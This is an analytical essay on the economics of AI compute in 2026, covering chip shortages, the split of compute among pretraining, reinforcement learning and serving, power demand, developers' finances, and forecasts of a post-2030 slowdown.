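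The upper figure is unrealistic as a forecast at current prices because it assumes that every one of these engineers spends $300 a day, the most that Apple reportedly allows some of its own engineers. That would total over $1 trillion a year. The lower figure is more plausible and well within capacity.

Other features of the estimate make capacity look more plentiful than it is. OpenAI uses about half of its chips for R&D, and Epoch AI guesses that leading models such as GPT-5.5 are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6. A company also needs enough chips for its busiest hour and can't rely on using a competitor's spare chips. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI compute. Better algorithms add uncertainty because they let smaller models do existing work but also make new uses affordable.

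The rental price of chips is better evidence of a shortage than any of these token counts. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Buyers were competing for chips even though the total supply was growing quickly.

A later measurement suggests that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than Epoch AI first estimated. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If demand still grows tenfold a year, it will outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. The faster growth in supply helps inference more than pretraining, which depends more on arithmetic.

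### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models used up their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Scientific American reports that Anthropic made sessions count more heavily against the limits at peak times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Kim (2026) describes in the newsletter Tech Brew how some users began planning their workdays around peak hours and limit resets.

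Flat-rate subscriptions make such limits hard to avoid. A person who uses an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which isn't true of most internet services. Heim says companies could raise prices but have preferred to limit use so that everyone keeps some access. Companies can also send easy questions to smaller models. A few weeks before the complaints, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said the company had lowered a default setting for the model's reasoning.

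Longer thinking is a less dependable substitute for pretraining when chips are scarce. A developer can cut thinking time immediately, whereas a finished pretraining run keeps its value however busy the chips are.

OpenAI began closing Sora, its video-generation service, as the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex rose to four million a week. Closing Sora frees chips for other products or for research, so the closure is a sign of pressure on OpenAI's compute. It is not evidence that inference took chips from training or the reverse.

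Chips also moved between companies. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had been using, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Josh You puts the price at up to $15 billion a year and the size of Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100 equivalents. If all the money were for Colossus 1, each H100 equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, almost three times the $2 often used in cost estimates for AI training. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Josh You still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. By October, Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from xAI's parent company, SpaceX, through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

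More spending could not end the shortage quickly. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, which still wasn't enough to meet demand. Heim explains that chip factories lose money unless they run close to full capacity, so their owners hesitate to build more when future demand is uncertain. Makers of the gas turbines that generate power for data centres are cautious for similar reasons after a decade of flat sales.

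### What can move between pretraining, RL and serving

Developers can use most of their chips for either training or inference. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses software to assign work among them. This flexibility took years of investment, so a smaller developer may not have it.

The network between the chips is a bigger obstacle. In pretraining, all the chips work on one model and must combine their results before each update. If a developer splits the pretraining of a trillion-parameter model between two data centres, each centre must send the other about 2 terabytes per update, at two bytes per parameter. A run that makes 400,000 updates in 90 days has about 19 seconds for each, so the connection must carry more than 800 gigabits per second. Companies can build such links or combine results less often, but they can't use just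 any spare chips.

RL rollouts need far less communication because a rack that generates them holds a complete copy of the model, as it does when it serves customers. After each update, a data centre has to receive the new parameters, about 500 gigabytes for a model stored like Kimi K2.6. If updates come once an hour, a connection of about 1 gigabit per second is enough. A rollout of 500,000 tokens is only a few megabytes of text, so sending the results back takes almost no capacity.

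The part of RL that updates the model still needs closely connected chips, as pretraining does. But generation took 84% to 91% of RL time in the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier. Most of the chip time in RL could therefore come from scattered sites, including those a company built to serve customers.

Rollouts can also run on serving chips that are idle when demand is low. At least one company already generates training data this way. Suppose a developer needs a million chips at the busiest hour but only 600,000 on average. The unused time adds up to 9.6 million chip-hours a day, more than three times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A pretraining run could hardly use this time, because the set of available chips would keep changing. Rollouts run independently of one another, so a developer can start them on any free chips and stop them when customer demand returns.

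A company with many customers can generate some of its RL rollouts on chips it has to pay for anyway to serve those customers, while its pretraining runs need chips of their own. If RL and pretraining improve a model equally per FLOP, such a company therefore has a reason to prefer RL.

The advantage doesn't remove the delays that long rollouts cause. The idle hours available for rollouts may also shrink, because Anthropic encourages customers to use its models at off-peak times.

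### Power for training and inference

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. If serving used half of the company's compute, and chips draw about the same power for serving as for other work, serving accounted for roughly 0.95 gigawatts.

The location of power matters more for pretraining than for inference or RL. At OpenAI's ratio, a pretraining run on 500,000 H100 equivalents needs about 0.55 gigawatts at one site or at several closely connected ones. A 10-megawatt site could hold only about 9,000, which is too few for a leading pretraining run but enough to run many copies of a model for customers or RL. A developer that can't find one very large grid connection can still expand inference and RL at smaller sites.

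In a July 2025 paper cited by Scientific American, Anthropic projected that the US AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. The article also cites the International Energy Agency's projection that global data-centre electricity use will double by 2030. Both totals combine training and inference, and the agency's also includes data centres that do no AI work.

Inference's share in 2030 depends mostly on how much faster its power use grows than that of R&D. If both start from half at the end of 2025, as OpenAI's did, the shares five years later would be:

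| Yearly growth of inference relative to R&D | Inference share at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| equal | 50% |
| 1.25 times as fast | 75% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 88% |
| 2 times as fast | 97% |

For example, if R&D power doubles each year and inference power triples, inference grows 1.5 times as fast. The result is so sensitive to this ratio that any precise forecast for 2030 should be treated with caution. OpenAI's spending figures imply that everything other than R&D will grow about twice as fast as R&D from 2025 to 2026. That pace is unlikely to continue for five years because, under the allocation rule described earlier, a company that used 97% of its compute for serving could usually do better by moving some back to training.

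Inference's share of power also depends on what counts as inference. RL rollouts and researchers' coding agents generate text in the same way as a customer's chatbot. Suppose serving customers takes half the power, R&D takes the other half, and a quarter of the R&D power goes to rollouts and coding agents. Inference's share is then 50% if only customer use counts, or 62.5% if all text generation does.

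### What serving customers pays for

According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was about two and a half times its revenue in early 2025, or $2.51 per dollar earned in the first quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, that had fallen to 48 cents, or $5.6 billion against $11.6 billion in revenue. Revenue by then covered all of Anthropic's compute, including what it used for research.

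Serving alone must cost even less. If it took 40% to 60% of the $5.6 billion, it used between 19 and 29 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving at least 70 cents for research compute, staff and other costs. As long as this holds and more chips are for sale, a new customer pays for more compute than they use.

Revenue also helps developers borrow and sign long contracts. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading companies' compute.

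Customer demand grows faster than data centres can be built. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion and its spending on compute and infrastructure to nearly $10 billion, or up to 59 cents per dollar of revenue. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blamed short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year deals. Until the cheaper capacity arrives, serving each new customer either uses chips that research could use or requires Anthropic to rent expensive ones.

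Higher revenue can't give the industry as a whole more chips until manufacturers produce more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When demand grows faster than that, higher revenue mainly affects which companies get the chips. Anthropic gained Colossus 1 because xAI gave it up, so the compute that a successful company's customers pay for can leave another company with less for training.

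OpenAI and Anthropic have gained more from inference demand than they have lost. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Its planned R&D compute spending for 2026 is about twice 2025's, even though serving takes a larger share. Without customers to serve, OpenAI could have used a larger share of its chips for training, but it probably would have had far fewer chips.

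This depends on demand continuing to grow. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, while price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If revenue falls short, Anthropic will still owe most of that money. It would then have spare chips for training but less money for other research expenses, or it would have to rent the chips out, as xAI did.

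## Whether reinforcement learning and inference would soften a slowdown after 2030

AI companies can keep buying chips at the current pace only if revenue and investment keep growing quickly. If that growth slows, total compute might grow about 1.5 times a year instead of 4, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 20 months. RL and longer thinking kept models improving while pretraining paused in 2024 and 2025, but the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres was roughly tripling each year then. After a slowdown, RL and longer thinking would have to keep models improving with far less new compute.

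### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the cost of training systems. The system planned for OpenAI at Abilene in 2026 would have about 160 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which is growth by a factor of 3.55 a year. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, so most of the increase came from larger budgets. If this growth continued, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 cost borderline plausible and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then.

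Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. Nesov calculated that training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

RL might have made up for this slowdown, but in spring 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that it kept helping beyond a modest amount of training. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 worked solutions brought its performance close to that of models trained with RL, which suggested that RL mostly brought out abilities the base model already had. Text would also run short, because a model trained on the 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while recent open models had used 36 to 40 trillion. Nesov did not predict decades of slow progress but could not rule them out if RL failed to scale and no other breakthrough came.

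One reader of the post estimated that chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and chip efficiency by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56. Nesov reached almost the same figure by assuming that investment would grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, which moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. According to another reply, companies need time to learn to use new chips, so if compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. A more pessimistic reply was that chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so chips may also improve more slowly if sales stop growing.

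Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money therefore have to wait longer each time. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster that the earlier trend would put around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

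Nesov returned to the subject in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), with estimates for the largest pretraining run behind each year's models:

| Model year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | — |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 times |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 times |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 times |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 times |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 times |

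Training compute would grow by an average of about 4 times a year until 2029 and 1.7 times a year afterwards. Nesov expects pretraining to improve models about two thirds as much from 2028 to 2031 as from 2026 to 2028, which is less than half as much per year. The absolute figures are guesses, since companies rarely publish their training compute, and sudden advances in algorithms could make the forecast wrong.

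### What moving compute can achieve

A simple model can be used to estimate how much a developer could gain by giving RL a larger share of training compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in either pretraining or RL compute adds 10 points to a capability score. If total training compute quadruples each year and the split between pretraining and RL stays the same, the score rises by 20 × log₁₀(4), or about 12 points a year. If compute grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the score rises by about 3.5 points a year.

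Now suppose that RL takes 10% of training compute when the slowdown begins, and the developer raises this to 50% over two years. RL's share grows about 2.2 times a year. Because the total is also growing, RL compute grows 3.4 times a year, almost as fast as before the slowdown. But pretraining's share falls from 90% to 50%, so its compute grows by only 25% over the two years. The shift adds:

10 × log₁₀(50 / 10) + 10 × log₁₀(50 / 90) = 7.0 − 2.6 = 4.4 points

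| Years after the slowdown begins | Growth stays at 4 times a year | Growth falls to 1.5, same split | Growth falls to 1.5, RL share rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 14 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 72 | 21 | 25.6 |

The shift is worth about 15 months of progress at the slower rate, which is equivalent to less than five months at the old rate. From the third year on, the score rises by 3.5 points a year with or without the shift. The developer can't repeat the gain, because in this model raising RL's share above 50% loses more from pretraining than it gains from RL.

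These numbers are favorable to RL. In Ord's estimates, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 15 points to the score, while a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5. The best share for RL is then 25% of training compute, and raising it from 10% to 25% adds only 0.8 points. Raising it to 50% would leave the score slightly lower than keeping it at 10%.

Moving chips from customers or experiments to training works the same way. Doubling training's share of all compute gives a one-time gain of 6 points in the score. Epoch AI estimates that giving training a larger share could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for only another one or two years.

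### Whether better algorithms would keep coming

The model leaves out improvements in algorithms, which could matter more than any change in the split. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about 10 times a year. Larger training runs account for a factor of 4, which leaves 2.5 for algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at that rate while compute growth fell to 1.5 times a year, effective compute would still grow 3.75 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 57% of the old pace, compared with 29% for compute alone.

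The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain from algorithms at 2 to 6 times a year, which would keep progress at 53% to 69% of its old pace. It also reports that experts disagree about whether such growth can last beyond 2030.

Algorithmic progress may slow along with compute growth, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experimental compute is the main limit on algorithmic progress. In its model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. If compute growth slowed from 4x to 1.5x a year, the time horizon would double every 24 months instead of every 7.

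OpenAI projects that its spending growth will slow from about 2028. Based on those projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. Reaching an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. These dates are probably too late, because the trend data end in 2025 and capabilities at some companies have since improved faster.

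The model's main test also provides little evidence about RL, because it used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in pretraining compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that the link between compute and time horizon held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude in these families, with some levelling off at the top.

Another reason to expect slower algorithmic progress is that some improvements help mainly at large scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers who keep enlarging their runs have gained far more from new pretraining algorithms than those who train small models. If runs grow more slowly, developers lose part of that benefit even if researchers keep having good ideas.

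Some evidence from Anthropic, however, suggests that better methods can bring gains without record-sized runs. The company has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for all training. But its strongest models may be exceptions, since Nesov guesses that pretraining Mythos 5 alone took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Inference could also raise the growth rate, instead of adding a one-off gain, if AI agents use it to improve algorithms. METR believes that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as two feedback loops, one through better training and one through cheaper inference. Progress accelerates on its own only if their combined strength exceeds one, which roughly means that each 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%.

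The evidence it cites on inference is not encouraging, because agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, soon found the easy improvements and gained much less from further spending. Other research problems may offer larger gains, but a company would need to keep finding such problems to make up for slower growth in compute.

### What would make the slowdown gentler

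Chips last for years, so a company with a flat budget still adds to its stock. Suppose a company's compute grew from 25 units to 100 in the past year, and it keeps spending the same amount on chips each year. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year and no chips retire, the stock grows by a factor of 2.05 in the first year, 1.72 in the second and 1.58 in the third, approaching 1.4 only gradually. But older chips also need power, so a company short of electricity might have to retire them early.

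Nesov's 2026 forecast depends partly on reusing older chips. By the end of 2029, a leading company might have 28 gigawatts of compute. Its newest systems could serve the largest models, which need a lot of fast memory, freeing about 7 gigawatts of older Nvidia chips for pretraining.

Developers would also keep each base model longer, since a run ten times as large would take almost six years to become affordable. OpenAI has already done something similar with GPT-4o, if SemiAnalysis is right that later OpenAI models share its base. With fewer pretraining runs, a company would have more compute for RL and more time to collect good tasks. But Beren Millidge warns that repeatedly training the same base model brings smaller and smaller gains.

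Training runs could also last longer. Nesov assumed runs of about 3.5 months and expects them to lengthen when methods and hardware change more slowly. Extending a run to nine months would increase its compute 2.6-fold, but this would be a one-time gain. Epoch AI's trend suggests that frontier runs may reach that length by 2027 anyway.

RL may have more room to improve than pretraining, which researchers have refined for longer. Epoch AI notes that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to new subjects rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and programming. More efficient methods would get more out of each FLOP of RL without taking chips from other uses. But by 2030, companies will have had about six years to find the easiest improvements and raise RL's share of compute from its low starting point, so they probably won't be able to repeat the easy gains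 of 2024 and 2025.

### Concentrating inference on a few problems

Even if total inference compute grows slowly, a company can use much more of it on a few problems. Suppose it answers a billion questions a day and sets aside 1% of its inference compute for 1,000 hard problems. Each of these gets 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary answer. By Ord's exchange rate between inference and pretraining, that is equivalent to about 460 times the pretraining compute. If pretraining compute grew 1.5 times a year, it would take 15 years to increase that much.

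Few problems would benefit to that extent. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts may replace at most a tenfold increase in training. They work best when a program can confirm success, as in the attack on the signature scheme HAWK. The model must also already have some chance of solving the problem.

Concentrating inference compute on a problem gives another one-off gain, because at some point more compute stops helping. But the number of problems that get this much compute can keep growing. If each year chips provide 1.5 times as much compute and better algorithms cut the compute each search needs by two-thirds, the company can run 4.5 times as many large searches as the year before. AI could then produce more discoveries each year even while the models themselves improved slowly.

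### Ord's case for longer timelines

Ord concluded in October 2025 that the poor returns to reinforcement learning will probably delay very capable AI. Most later gains would have to come from longer answers.

Relying on inference scaling could also slow the growth in compute. A company can recover the cost of a larger pretraining run by attracting more customers, but the added cost of longer answers rises with every customer. Ord argues that a company can make each answer use ten times as many tokens only if tokens become ten times cheaper or customers pay more. If neither happens, inference scaling won't fund the next round of chips.

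One reader replied that RL lets models complete longer tasks, which are worth more, so customers will pay more for them. The reader also expected the next thousandfold increase in RL compute to help at least as much as the last. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful but doubted that most customers would pay 100 or 1,000 times as much. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that demand for expensive work is large, but it doesn't show that demand can grow 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

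In another reply, a reader questioned whether RL would always scale so poorly. The reader argued that companies had increased RL compute faster than their supply of good tasks because compute was cheap at that scale. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks, which should improve the returns. The reader guessed that matching 100 times the pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, rather than the million times in Ord's estimate. In the worked model, RL's optimal share of training compute would then be 33% to 40%. Ord accepted that increasing rollout length could explain part of the weak returns.

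Ord's more precise forecast, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), allowed for a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. Ord still saw room for about two more tenfold increases in RL compute, but guessed that the boost to AI progress from adding chips would roughly halve. A new way of using compute could restore that boost.

### How 2026 changed the two arguments

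Nesov's doubts about RL have weakened the most. After AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even with fairly small models, and solved some open technical problems, Nesov concluded that RL does more than bring out existing abilities. Nesov also came to think that AI companies could earn enough to pay for larger training systems before 2030. Spending in 2026 supports this, although a single $770 billion system would cost more than the largest cloud companies together planned to invest that year.

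The part of Nesov's argument about compute has held up better. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss suggests that larger runs and better methods still improve base models. If so, slower growth in compute would reduce one source of progress, and RL would have to make up for more.

The evidence for Ord's view is mixed. The best public scores were still on their earlier trend in mid-August 2026, and the slowdown Ord expects from 2027 has yet to be tested. The return to pretraining fits Ord's view that RL could not sustain progress alone for long, as does METR's tentative explanation that RL and longer answers contributed less to OpenAI's gains in 2026. But the return to pretraining also means that adding chips still improves models in more ways than Ord originally concluded, at least while companies can afford many more of them.

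### Which uses would feel a slowdown least

People who use AI for tasks it already does well would notice little of a slowdown. They don't need a more capable model, and the price of the same performance would keep falling as chips and algorithms improved, though perhaps more slowly than in 2026.

Progress would also slow less on valuable problems with checkable answers than on most others. A company can spend a very large inference budget on finding a proof, a security flaw or a faster program, and it needs to find the answer only once. RL is also strongest in these areas, because automatic graders are easier to build there.

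A slowdown would delay progress more on work that needs sound judgement over weeks or months. Whitfill and colleagues found that delays grow with task length and required reliability, because models need to improve more to do these tasks and more of that improvement comes after compute growth slows. Work that needs such judgement is also often hard to grade, so developers can't easily substitute more RL or repeated attempts for a better base model.

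Customers who want the best model at a low flat rate would also notice the slowdown early, because they can't pay for models to think much longer. Benchmarks that ignore cost might barely show it at first. Ord expects that METR's time horizons could keep rising partly because evaluators and companies spend more on inference for each task.
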